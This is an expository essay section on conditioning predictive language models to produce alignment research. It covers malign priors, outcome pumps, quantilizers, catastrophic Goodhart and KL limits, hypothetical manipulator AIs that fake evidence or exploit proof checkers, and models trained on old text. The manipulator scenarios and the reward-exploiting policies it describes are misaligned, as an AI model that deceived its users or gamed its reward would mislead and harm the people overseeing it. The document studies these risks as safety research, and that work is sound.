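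In the comments on nostalgebraist's post, one commenter considers the argument irrelevant to systems built from language models, because such systems could recognise and discount universes run by malign agents, as people can. Another thinks the argument is still useful as an extreme example of what happens when a system starts with the wrong prior. A comment on Wyeth's post notes that any real system would use an approximation, and that the argument might or might not apply to it.

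The same question came up in the comments on Jermyn's post about Alice and the patient researchers. One commenter was nervous about unlikely imaginary worlds because the Solomonoff prior is malign. Told to imagine a world without computer simulations, a model might predict not a religion that distrusts computers but a deceptive AI that took over years ago and is now making the world behave strangely so that people will simulate it and let it into their own world. Another participant answered that a trained model's prior comes from the enormous amount of text it has seen, and that there is no reason for it to favour short descriptions over what usually happens in the world. This participant asked why the AI's strange behaviour would be more probable than people happening to do something strange.

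The answer is partly right, because a model learns from its training data that people often do strange things, which raises h for conditions that merely sound odd. But the data can't rule out a manipulator whose world looks normal until the moment of the condition, because that hypothesis fits everything the model has seen. Here the model's beliefs depend on how it generalises, which training reveals little about.

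The commenter also gave a reason that doesn't involve description lengths. If we assume our own world is safe, the worlds reachable from it by ordinary events are mostly safe too. When a condition is very unlikely to come about through those events, more of its probability will tend to come from other pasts, some of them dangerous. This is the same comparison as between h and m × s, and it applies even to a model that has never considered a simulation. The commenter preferred to ask only for worlds that are reasonably probable given the present.

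## Does conditioning search less hard than optimisation?

The advice to ask only for reasonably probable worlds assumes that conditioning on success searches less hard than optimising for the surest way to achieve it. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* defends this assumption with the example that the most likely way to get a lot of paperclips is to buy them in a shop. The opposing view is that a plan that could bring about a very difficult outcome is dangerous whoever produced it, because the danger comes from carrying it out.

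### The outcome pump

The best-known illustration of the opposing view is the outcome pump, a thought experiment from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. A user who chooses heads and tosses a coin always sees heads. The user can also set different chances of a reset for different outcomes. With a 99% chance of a reset on heads and 1% on tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times in 100.

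In the story, a man in a wheelchair uses the pump to get his mother out of a burning building. He sets it so that a reset becomes less likely the further she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes everything the wisher values, because nobody can list all the bad routes to an outcome in advance.

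The pump works by Bayes' rule, with the chance of avoiding a reset in place of P(success | plan). It therefore favours common routes, and some readers have objected that it would normally save the mother. Suppose that firefighters have a 1 in 100 chance of carrying her out in the next twenty minutes, and that an explosion has a one in a million chance of throwing her out. If the man asks only that she be outside, the explosion accounts for about 0.01% of the outcomes. The explosion becomes likely if the chance of avoiding a reset rises steeply with her distance from the building. If the explosion would throw her 200 metres and the firefighters would carry her 50, and the greater distance is 100,000 times as likely to avoid a reset, the explosion's share rises to 91%. Asking for her to be 100 metres away within five seconds would have a similar effect, since hardly anything else could move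 her that far in that time.

Other readers defend the story by pointing out that the pump uses the probabilities of physics, which may be nothing like what people expect. A chance event that ignites some gas could be more probable than one that brings the firefighters sooner. This defence applies less well to language models, whose base distribution comes from human writing, where rescues are far more common than explosions that throw people clear.

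*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* compares a predictive model to an outcome pump weighted by how likely each world is, given ours. It also uses an example from a Harry Potter fan novel to show how the method can go wrong. A character decides to alter any note from the future that doesn't contain the right password, so the only consistent history should be one where the note is correct. The note that arrives reads "Do not mess with time", which is also consistent and easier to bring about.

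In 2024 Yudkowsky added a comment that the essay's point is how much information it takes to specify human values, and that it is not literally about AI. The story shows that a simple condition can have terrible solutions. How often a model would produce such a solution depends on the probability the model gives it under that condition.

### How much conditioning can amplify a bad plan

There is a simple limit on this. The probability that a plan is bad and also succeeds can't be higher than the probability that it is bad, so

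P(bad plan | success) = P(bad plan and success) / P(success) ≤ P(bad plan) / P(success)

If one plan in a million is bad and one in a thousand succeeds, at most one successful plan in a thousand is bad. The figure is lower unless every bad plan succeeds. "Bad" can mean anything, including harms nobody has thought of. This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry about endless exceptions, because the user doesn't need to list the bad plans as long as they are rare in total.

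The limit gets weaker as the requested success gets rarer. If one plan in a million is bad, as before, and one in ten achieves the requested success, then at most one in 100,000 of the successful plans is bad. If only one plan in a million achieves it, all the successful plans could be bad, so the limit guarantees nothing. The limit also applies to each request separately, so a user who makes a thousand requests, each with a limit of one in a thousand, could plausibly get a bad plan. If bad plans are already common in the base distribution, the limit is weak even for easy requests.

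The paperclip example also depends on the size of the request. For ten thousand paperclips, the model would predict a purchase from a shop. Ten thousand trillion, at about a gram each, would take about five years of the world's steel production, so no ordinary purchase would meet the request. The model would have to predict something strange, possibly a machine whose goal is to make paperclips.

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent designed with a limit like this. It ranks the plans in a base distribution by how well it expects them to turn out, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to their base probabilities. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so expected harm can't rise by more than that factor.

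For the charity in the first section, setting q to 10% keeps the unusual scheme, which has a base probability of 1%, and fills the rest of that 10% with the matching sponsor. The scheme then comes up 10% of the time and the director succeeds 18% of the time, compared with 12% and 17% when conditioning on success. Setting q to 1% selects the scheme every time. A quantilizer's user chooses the limit directly, whereas the limit in conditioning depends on how rare success is, which is hard to know for a problem nobody has solved.

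### Sampling and maximising

Choosing the plan with the highest P(success | plan) ignores how likely people are to propose each plan, so it has no such limit. A plan that people would propose once in a billion tries is chosen if its chance of success is slightly higher than the others'.

Raising the guidance weight w of Frans and colleagues to get better plans moves a model from conditioning towards optimisation. At w = 1 the model conditions in the ordinary way. As w grows, it settles on the plan with the highest chance of success among those to which the base model gives any probability. In the charity example, no plan can become more than 13 times as likely as under the base model at w = 1, but at w = 3 the limit is 129.

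Best-of-n selection, a common way to improve a language model's answers, also lies between conditioning and optimisation. The developer draws n answers from the model and keeps the highest-scoring one. A bad answer can be chosen only if it is among those drawn, so selection raises the chance of a bad answer by a factor of at most n. Best-of-1,000 therefore has the same limit as conditioning on a success that happens one time in a thousand.

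Researchers also measure the change from the base distribution with KL divergence, the quantity that a KL penalty penalises. It is the average of log(new probability / base probability) over outputs from the new distribution. For conditioning on a success with probability p, it equals log(1/p). For best-of-n, it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Conditioning on a one-in-a-thousand success therefore gives 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and best-of-1,000 gives at most 5.9.

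Conditioning on success can amount to a lot of search. The most direct way to sample from P(plan | success) is to draw plans and test them until one succeeds, which takes a thousand draws on average if one plan in a thousand succeeds. A trained model doesn't do this, but if its answers follow the conditional distribution, they are as good as plans found this way. Conditioning still searches less hard than maximising, because the equivalent search stops at the first success instead of continuing to the best plan.

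### Selecting for what the camera shows

The difference between sampling and maximising matters most when the measure of success can be wrong. In the diamond example from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the user can only judge success by whether the camera shows a diamond. Suppose that ordinary security plans keep the diamond in view 95% of the time, with small differences between them. One plan in a million puts a picture of the diamond on a screen in front of the lens, so the camera always shows a diamond. The chance of getting this plan depends on whether the user samples from the successful plans or picks the plan most likely to succeed.

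| Method | Chance of the plan with the screen |
|---|---|
| Condition on the camera showing a diamond | about 1 in a million |
| Best of 1,000 plans, scored by how likely the camera is to show a diamond | 0.1% |
| Best of 1,000,000 plans, scored the same way | 63% |
| Choose the plan with the highest score | 100% |

Both methods use the same faulty measure. Conditioning leaves the trick about as rare as it was, but the maximiser always finds it because no plan without it looks quite as good on camera. This danger is why Hubinger and colleagues object to choosing the plan with the best predicted result.

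Conditioning loses this advantage when honest success is rare. If the thieves are so skilled that ordinary plans keep the diamond in view one time in a million, the plan with the screen makes up half of the successes. The calculation is the same as for the manipulator's share, but here nobody has to be trying to deceive the model's user.

Yudkowsky's story includes a safeguard that fails in the same way. The outcome pump has an Emergency Regret Button that makes a reset almost certain when pressed, so the pump avoids outcomes in which the user presses it. As the man reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes him. The safeguard relies on the observation that the user didn't press the button, which also holds if he died before he could press it.

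### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when one selects very hard on a measure of success that occasionally produces enormous errors. The measured score is U = V + X, where V is the real value and X is the error. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger, and light-tailed if very large errors quickly become improbable enough to ignore.

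Suppose each extra point of real value is ten times as rare as the last, and the chance that the error is at least t points is 1 in 1,000t³. A plan can then reach a high score through real value or through error. The table shows how often a high score reflects real value, ignoring plans that reach it through a mix of both.

| Requested score | Chance that the plan is really that good | Chance of an error that large | Share of high scores that are real |
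|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 27,000 | 96% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 125,000 | 56% |
| 8 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 512,000 | 0.5% |

A request for 3 points mostly gets good plans, and a request for 8 mostly gets ordinary plans with huge errors. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the real value, and the real value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the average real value of the plans that pass a threshold falls back to the base average as the threshold rises without limit. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. "Catastrophic" here means that the selection achieves nothing, not that the plans are harmful.

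Conditioning on an imperfect measure can still work very well. Asking for ever higher scores provably brings ever higher real value if the error is independent of the real value, the probability of large errors falls faster than any exponential, and real value has no upper limit.

It matters a lot whether the errors in the scores are independent of the plans' real value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which real value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Plans with values between −1 and 1 get scores with errors that have a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans get exact scores. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. Yet a score of 6 is about a million times as likely to come from one of the middling plans as from a plan worth 6. As the winning score rises, the average value of the winners should tend to 1, because better middling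 plans need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but either value is far below the score.

### Why a KL limit is weaker

Developers who fine-tune a model on a learned reward usually add a KL penalty, hoping that a model close to its base distribution can't exploit errors in the reward. This limit is weaker than the one on conditioning because KL divergence is an average, while conditioning limits how much the probability of each plan can rise. For example, conditioning on a success with a probability of 35% gives a KL divergence of about 1.05 nats from the base model, and it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million bad plan to at most 3 in a million. A fine-tuned policy with the same KL divergence could use the bad plan about 10% of the time and otherwise behave normally.

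With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can exploit the reward with a smaller departure from the base distribution as the exploit gets more extreme. The policy can raise its average score by ten points by using a plan that scores t points with a probability of about 10/t. The table compares the departure needed when the base probability of scoring above t is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is e^(−t) (light-tailed).

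| Score of the exploit (t) | How often the policy uses it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Such a policy almost always behaves like the base model, so if real value is light-tailed, it is no more useful than the base model. The proof does not show that training would find these policies. They think it more likely that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL divergence would both grow, possibly along with real value. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed level, where the easiest way to raise an already high reward may be to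 make the exploits more extreme and let the quality of the other answers drop.

Setting a maximum reward avoids the problem. If the reward is always between 0 and R, the best policy under a penalty of strength β makes no answer more than e^(R/β) times as likely as before, which restores a limit like the one on conditioning. But a maximum distorts goals that have extreme outcomes. For example, a stock-trading program with a capped reward would get no extra reward for making gains or avoiding losses beyond the limits.

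Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy-tailed scores. On 16,000 texts generated by a chat model, the larger reward model's scores were close to a bell curve, which is light-tailed. Its scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were mostly consistent with a light tail, but one outlier made the result ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring text. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was so unlikely to write it that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

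The search covered very little of the possible text, and researchers can observe only the total score, not the error. The result is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that optimising hard against small reward models reduces quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors in real reward models are related to true value, which would break the independence assumption. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason fine-tuning on human ratings has worked.

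These tests provide little evidence about conditioning on documents. A paper that wrongly claims to solve alignment is as large an error as possible, and such papers are probably much more common than real solutions.

### Plans that only a powerful search could find

In an online conversation in September 2021, Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, asked Yudkowsky about an AI that only wrote plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky answered that the plans themselves could be dangerous. He imagined a time machine that has no mind or desires but always gives the outputs that lead to the most paperclips. If building nanomachines that kill the programmers would produce more paperclips, it outputs the instructions. The DNA sequences in those instructions would be no safer if people retyped them into an email to a laboratory. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* similarly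 attributes the danger to the "raw difficulty of the search", which is the same whether an AI acts or only outputs plans.

Ngo then suggested a planner that solves problems in imaginary situations, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues want from a predictive model. Yudkowsky accepted that this could be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He argued that a plan that would harm its readers in the imaginary situation might harm the real readers too, and that anyone could give the planner a real situation without changing the planner itself. He also replied that getting powerful help by predicting text doesn't avoid the difficulty, because a model able to predict text about deep reasoning would need the same general abilities.

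Yudkowsky argued that if the feats that could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI didn't need superintelligence, people could already do them. If he is right, the base probability of a successful human plan is close to zero, and the limit on conditioning gives no protection. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* covers such requests in less detail than paperclips, and acknowledges that unlikely conditions might come true in ways the user didn't intend.

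Yudkowsky made an exception for mathematics. If a computer-checkable proof were enough to save the world, he would make producing one the main line of research, though he wasn't sure how to do so safely. Computer checking leaves little room for error in measuring success, and a proof does less on its own than a set of laboratory instructions. The argument that powerful plans are dangerous therefore applies least to such proofs, where conditioning on success is also most reliable.

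Rohin Shah defended a position between the two in an email exchange with Yudkowsky that November. Both agreed that AI systems able to produce high-impact plans are a major danger. But Shah argued that a written plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people carrying it out to notice where it leads, and he thought there was a fair chance that precautions based on this would work up to the level of ability people need. Yudkowsky replied that plans weak enough to be harmless would be no more useful than a rock, and gave the example of instructions for building nanomachinery, which would be megabytes long and impossible for a human to check.

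Most research requests don't ask for extremely rare results. If one set of research notes in a hundred is as good as a prizewinner's, asking for notes of that quality makes a bad plan at most a hundred times as likely. This limit is useful if only one plan in a million is bad and reviewers can tell good notes from notes that only look good. We can't set such a limit for a request for a full solution to alignment, because nobody knows how many attempts people would need to write one.

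## Can a condition rule out the manipulator?

Users who want a full solution to alignment can't count on manipulators being rare among the possible answers, but they can try to change the world the model predicts. Hubinger and colleagues examine eight ways to make a manipulator less likely or to live with the risk, none of which they present as a complete answer. They assume that if a model predicts what a malign superintelligence would write, reading the prediction is always fatal. This overstates the danger from a weak model's imitation, but users may not notice when a model becomes good enough to make the assumption true.

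### Machine-checkable proofs

One approach is to let the manipulator write the answer but accept only proofs that a computer can check, so an invalid proof is rejected no matter who wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because nobody knows how to state most of what people want from a powerful AI, such as a judgement about which experiment to run next, as a theorem. A clever manipulator might also exploit flaws in the checking program, and anyone who reads the proof is exposed to whatever else the manipulator put in it. The user could discard the proof once it passes and keep only the fact that the theorem is true, but would then lose any new ideas in the proof.

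### Slowing AI down in the predicted world

The simplest way to exclude manipulators is to ask only about the next few months, which leaves little time for new ones to appear. But a shorter deadline makes an extraordinary success less likely, so this only works for modest requests.

A user could instead ask about a longer period in which something holds AI back. In 2022, Jermyn suggested conditioning on a US ban on exporting chip designs. American companies design most of the specialised chips that AI needs, and factories abroad make them, so a ban would delay production by a few years while manufacturers built new factories in the US. The US has often adopted protectionist policies, so the model shouldn't give a ban a very low probability. Hubinger and colleagues suggest more drastic events, such as a disaster that destroys the chip factories, a severe solar flare, or a nuclear war that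 enough alignment researchers survive to continue their work.

More drastic events hold AI back more, but they are also less likely, so evidence of one points more strongly to an existing manipulator that faked it. To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose people have a 5% chance of solving the problem within ten years, and a new manipulator has a 2% chance of appearing in that time if nothing slows AI down. Suppose also that there is a 0.01% chance that a manipulator already exists and can fake any evidence, including evidence of the slowdown.

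| Event in the condition | Probability of the event | Chance that a new manipulator still appears | Manipulator's share of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2% | 29% |
| Ban on exporting chip designs | 10% | 0.5% | 11% |
| Destruction of the chip factories | 1% | 0.1% | 18% |
| Nuclear war that ends chip-making | 0.1% | 0% | 67% |

The export ban is the best choice here. A nuclear war would prevent new manipulators altogether, but the chance that it happens and the survivors then solve the problem is 1 in 20,000, half the probability that a manipulator already exists. Hubinger and colleagues think nuclear war is not that unlikely, and if its probability were 1%, the manipulator's share would fall to 17%. However, the calculation should use the probability the model assigns to war, not theirs.

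These conditions also have dangerous uses. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a government could ask for weapon designs from a world where a global war had prevented advanced AI. A terrorist group could ask about a world where a pandemic had prevented it, and then try to make the virus.

### Evidence that an existing manipulator can fake

Slowing AI down works against manipulators that don't exist yet, but not against one that already does. Each new condition multiplies the odds that a manipulator rather than a person wrote the text by

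P(evidence | manipulator) / P(evidence | people)

A condition therefore helps only if people are more likely than the manipulator to produce the evidence for it. If an existing manipulator can fake anything the user asks for, the numerator is 1 and the ratio cannot be less than 1, so a condition can raise the manipulator's share but cannot reduce it below the baseline probability that the manipulator already exists. Suppose the odds of a manipulator are 1 to 100 and the user conditions on newspaper reports that a disaster has destroyed every large computer. If such reports would appear one time in a thousand in a world without a manipulator, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of a manipulator.

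The limit is lower if the manipulator can't fake everything. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022) assumes that it can, and Jermyn commented on how much of the argument depends on this assumption. Hubinger and colleagues later acknowledged that it isn't fully true. If an existing manipulator had only a 1% chance of faking both the war in the table and the solution, its share would be about 2% instead of 67%. So it's better to condition on evidence that would be hard to fake than on evidence that is just surprising.

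Very unlikely evidence can also make a model infer that it is reading a prompt. Training data contain many prompts, and for a strange enough observation, "somebody wrote this to get a prediction" may be the best explanation. The model might then write more of the prompt instead of the research paper the user wanted. Labelling text with its date and web address makes this less likely. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users could reliably hide that a text is a prompt, because some real-world evidence, such as the factors of an extremely large number, is much easier to check than to produce. They would prefer models that recognise a prompt and still predict what would follow if the events were real. They expect AI companies to work on this anyway, since a model that only extends prompts is of little use.

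### Making AI unlikely before changing society

Some research may take much longer than the few years that an export ban would add. For such research, Jermyn suggests first using mild conditions to make advanced AI very unlikely for a time, then using that time to turn society away from AI. In one example, a religion emerges whose followers find dignity only in human work, and people explore space instead of building AI.

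The order matters because a hidden AI is a good explanation for many unlikely changes in people's values that all point the same way. Suppose such a change would happen one time in a thousand without interference, and there is a 2% chance that a new manipulator appears and causes it. The manipulator accounts for 95% of the worlds in which the change happens. If a shortage of chips has already cut the 2% chance to 1 in 10,000, the manipulator's share is 9%. This calculation leaves out manipulators that already exist, which could also have faked the shortage.

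The order that matters is the order of events in the predicted world. The order in which the conditions are typed makes no difference to an ideal predictor, because conditioning on two facts gives the same result either way. Jermyn also recommends making the changes gradually, perhaps one month at a time, and looking for the most likely path by which people alone would give up on AI.

One reader doubted there would be time for this, because a dangerous AI would probably exist before any model could predict a thousand years of alternative history. Jermyn wasn't sure, but thought that predicting longer histories was largely a matter of computing power, and that the amount needed might grow more slowly than the number of years.

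### Importing research from the future

Jermyn also has a more modest plan that needs no change to society. The user asks the model what will be on the Alignment Forum in five years, or conditions on researchers spending more of their time on the questions that seem most important. They could also ask what researchers five years from now wish they had worked on. They can make many such requests and combine the answers.

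This works if the research problem splits into parts that people can work on separately. If each step depends on the one before, the user could ask for the next five years of research, condition on all of it existing today, and ask for the five years after that. But people could hardly have produced five years of research overnight, so a powerful AI is almost certainly the best explanation for it. Hubinger and colleagues add that after enough rounds the model might correctly attribute the research to a predictive model. Even then, it might predict that such a model would be misaligned.

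Suppose each of five conditions has a probability of 0.1, both on its own and given the ones before it in a chain. Chained together, the five have a combined probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the user makes five separate requests instead, the condition in each request has a probability of 0.1. The table assumes that a manipulator already exists with a probability of 1 in 10,000, that it can fake any condition, and that separate answers are independent.

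| Number of conditions | Combined probability in one chain | Manipulator's share of the chained answer | Chance that a manipulator wrote any of the separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 91% | 0.5% |

Importing research is worse than the chain in the table, because the condition in each round has a probability far below one in ten. Users can still learn from one answer and ask a better question next time. The danger comes from telling the model that the earlier answer is already part of the world.

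Somebody still has to divide the problem into parts, and the user could ask the model to predict researchers who have found a good way to do this. Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about the related method of amplification, which breaks questions into smaller ones, has a model answer them, and trains the model on the combined answers. Training on these answers puts AI-written text into the training data, which makes the model more likely to predict AI authors later.

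### How many answers a user can draw

If each answer independently has a probability p of coming from a manipulator, Hubinger and colleagues calculate that a user can request roughly 1/p answers in parallel before expecting one from a manipulator. With p at 0.1%, this is 1,000 answers. The risk becomes serious well before then, since the chance of at least one answer coming from a manipulator is about 1% for ten answers and 10% for a hundred. It reaches 63% for a thousand.

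The limit doesn't apply if either all the answers come from manipulators or none do. Suppose the user thinks there is a 1% chance that manipulators are behind this kind of request, but the model assigns this a probability of either 0 or 1. The risk is then 1% whether the user draws one answer or ten thousand. If the model assigns a probability in between, each answer is a separate draw and the risk grows with each one. A user can't easily tell which case applies, because a 1% risk for a single answer is consistent with both.

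When answers are independent, a user could compare several and take the majority view. If each of five answers has a 10% chance of coming from a manipulator, the chance that three or more do is less than 1%. This works only if the user can compare the answers and generating a manipulator's answer isn't dangerous in itself. Hubinger and colleagues mention that the predicted AI might try to hack the computers that the model runs on. Voting also doesn't help when either all the answers come from a manipulator or none do.

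Acting on a predictive model's answers can also limit how improbable later conditions can be. People may do unusual things because of the answers, and each unusual event slightly raises the probability that a later model gives to a hidden AI. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend choosing actions that look reasonable, and taking a few with broad effects rather than many with narrow ones.

### Worlds where AI is more likely to be aligned

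A user could also accept that an AI wrote the answer but try to ensure that the AI is aligned. For example, a condition could state that the leading companies all build their AI systems by a method the user considers safe. But someone who knows how to build a safe AI could build it instead of predicting it. Predicting one is useful only if the condition adds something that is hard to get in reality, such as better cooperation between companies or much more thorough testing.

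Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on an announcement that a method works, without explaining it in detail. The effect depends on the model's prior probability that the method works. Suppose companies would announce success 80% of the time if the method worked and 20% of the time if it didn't. If the prior is 30%, the announcement raises the probability to 63%. If the prior is 0.1%, the announcement raises it only to 0.4%, and nearly all of the predicted announcements are mistaken or deceptive.

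Hubinger and colleagues think this approach depends too much on already having a good idea of how to align powerful AI, so they see it mainly as a backup. A user whose main condition excludes AI can add that any AI in the predicted world would come from a fairly safe method. This gives some protection if the main condition fails. It does not solve the problem of predictions that change their own outcome, and solving that may require a world without any powerful AI.

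### Asking the model what to ask, and asking for less

Another approach is to ask the model which conditions to use. People are more likely to make progress on this narrower question than to solve alignment, so the answer is more likely to come from a human author. But the user still needs a reason to trust the first answer, and the predicted researchers might conclude that there is no safe method. Careful developers could then have used their lead over competitors on an approach that doesn't work. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want people to work on the question now, partly because progress today makes the model more likely to predict that people will succeed later.

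Users can also ask for less, since ordinary text can be explained without a manipulator. In the strictest version, they ask only for what people would probably write anyway, and developers use other methods for anything beyond that. This version gives up the most ability.

Asking for too little has risks too. In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and Hubinger distinguish three risks: predicting a manipulator, someone else building a dangerous AI while the careful developers make little progress, and the project itself doing harm in other ways. They recommend accepting more of whichever risk is least probable to reduce the others, and in 2022 they judged the risk of predicting a manipulator to be very low. That risk has presumably grown as AI systems have improved.

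Whether conditioning on a solution is worthwhile depends on the baseline probability that a manipulator exists. Suppose a manipulator would always produce a solution, and people have a 5% chance of finding one if no manipulator exists. If the baseline is 1%, conditioning on a solution gives a human-written one about 83% of the time. If the baseline is 50%, it gives one about 5% of the time. Hubinger and colleagues similarly conclude that conditioning on a good outcome can be much better than hoping for it when the baseline is well below 50%. These percentages don't measure harm, however, and a manipulator's solution could be much worse than no solution.

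### Predicting only the past

The probability that a manipulator already exists sets the limit, and one could lower that probability by starting from an earlier date. A model trained only on text up to 2012 would give almost no probability to a powerful AI existing then. The user could ask it about alternative versions of the years since 2012. The disadvantages are that the model learns from less text, its training data includes no recent research, and it can't be used to look beyond the present. Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting large datasets now, while recent text is still mostly written by humans, so that developers can train models on them much later.

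A cheaper approach is to train the model on everything and then condition on a past that didn't happen, such as a nuclear war in 2020. If the training data include text from 2022, they show that there was no such war. The model might still predict what would have followed, but it might instead treat the prompt as fiction or as evidence that an AI had falsified the record. Jermyn worries that the training data will affect the predictions despite the condition. For example, a model conditioned on events that prevent the industrial revolution might still predict aeroplanes, because so much of its training text mentions them. One of Jermyn's plans therefore allows conditioning only on events after the training data end.

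Even with an early cut-off date, the model's own existence is a clue about later years. A model that takes this into account might predict only histories in which somebody builds it. Those histories might not include the slowdown the user asked for.

### Language models trained on old text

Several groups have trained models on old text alone, usually to study history or to test forecasts without hindsight. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest such model its developers know of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Researchers at the University of Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family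 of models with 4 billion parameters each, trained on 80 billion tokens. A summary on daily.dev lists the family's cut-off dates as 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946.

All these projects had to deal with later text in their training data. Library scans carry modern stamps and catalogue notes, old books come with new introductions, and some documents have the wrong date. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to remove text that didn't belong to the period, but talkie could still name the president in 1936 and had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues report that an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

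Fine-tuning can also bring in later ideas. Levine and colleagues used a modern AI system to judge talkie's answers during fine-tuning, and a smaller version trained this way answered in lists like those in online articles. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM to answer questions using only words from a pre-1913 source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the". But they used a modern AI system to write many of the questions and help choose the examples, so some modern influence may remain.

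Luo and colleagues checked the cut-off dates by measuring how surprising 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 were to each model. Events after the cut-off dates were more surprising to the models trained on old text, while a modern model's surprise stayed about the same across the period. They also compared the models on school science questions and on choosing a sensible ending for a short passage.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Easy science questions | Choosing an ending |
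|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

The models trained on old text are far behind a smaller modern model, but the cut-off date is only part of the reason. Levine and colleagues trained a model on modern text with the same design and computing power as talkie. It did better on average, but about half of its lead on knowledge questions disappeared when they removed questions that made no sense in 1930. Poor scans also lower performance. With the same computing power, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions performed only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A model with a 2012 cut-off could learn from digital text and avoid most of this problem.

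A harder question is whether a model can predict ideas that people had after its cut-off date. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on old text a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and 100 attempts at each new problem. The only correct programs were one line long or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model turned a program that encoded a cipher into one that decoded it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Performance improved slowly with model size.

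Predictions of events show similar limits. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie considered a second world war unlikely because "The madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." A thoughtful person in 1930 might have agreed, so one wrong forecast is weak evidence. On nearly 5,000 historical events, talkie's surprise rose after 1930, particularly for the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. Levine and colleagues hope to measure how much larger models improve. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, cites a less encouraging 2021 study by Lazaridou and colleagues, which found that language models do worse on text written after their training data and that making them larger doesn't fix this by itself.

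Models with more recent cut-off dates are more relevant to conditioning. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes ChronoGPT, a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024, trained only on text available by that year. Luo and colleagues say that the largest models in several such yearly series have 4 billion parameters. These are far too small to produce new alignment research, but researchers could use them to test whether a model trained on text up to 2012 predicts later research better when its prompt describes the conditions in which people did that research.

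### Dates, sources and AI-written text

Date labels could show which period a model is predicting without discarding recent text. According to *Wieszcz-XIX*, Dhingra and colleagues (2022) included the date in a model's input so that users could ask for facts true at a particular time, such as who held an office. This shows that dates can help a model keep facts from different times apart, but not that a model will predict what people would write in a year for which it has no data.

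Developers could also try to remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model would learn that AIs exist but that their writing never appears in its data. Conditioning on excellent research would then favour human authors even in a world with many AIs, and developers could keep recent human-written text in the data.

Hubinger and colleagues see three problems with this. Any AI text that gets through contradicts the rule that the model is supposed to learn. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of web pages contain AI text. If a filter removed 95% of those pages and no others, about 1.6% of the remaining pages would still contain it. The leaks into talkie's training data show how hard it is to exclude a kind of text completely. Developers would also have to decide whether pages that people wrote and AI edited count as AI text.

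Even with a perfect filter, the model might not learn the rule the filter applied, because nobody understands well how models generalise from the way developers collected their data. It might instead infer that AI text was rare, or that some detectable style never appeared. The most serious problem is that a manipulator could persuade people to write what it wanted, and that text would pass the filter because humans wrote it.

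Developers could also label AI text in the training data instead of deleting it. Hubinger and colleagues propose testing whether a model trained on the labeled text would reveal when it was predicting another AI. The user could ask for a text with a human label, or have the model fill in the label for a text it had just written. But text that a manipulator got people to write would still have the human label.

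### Testing which conditions a model accepts

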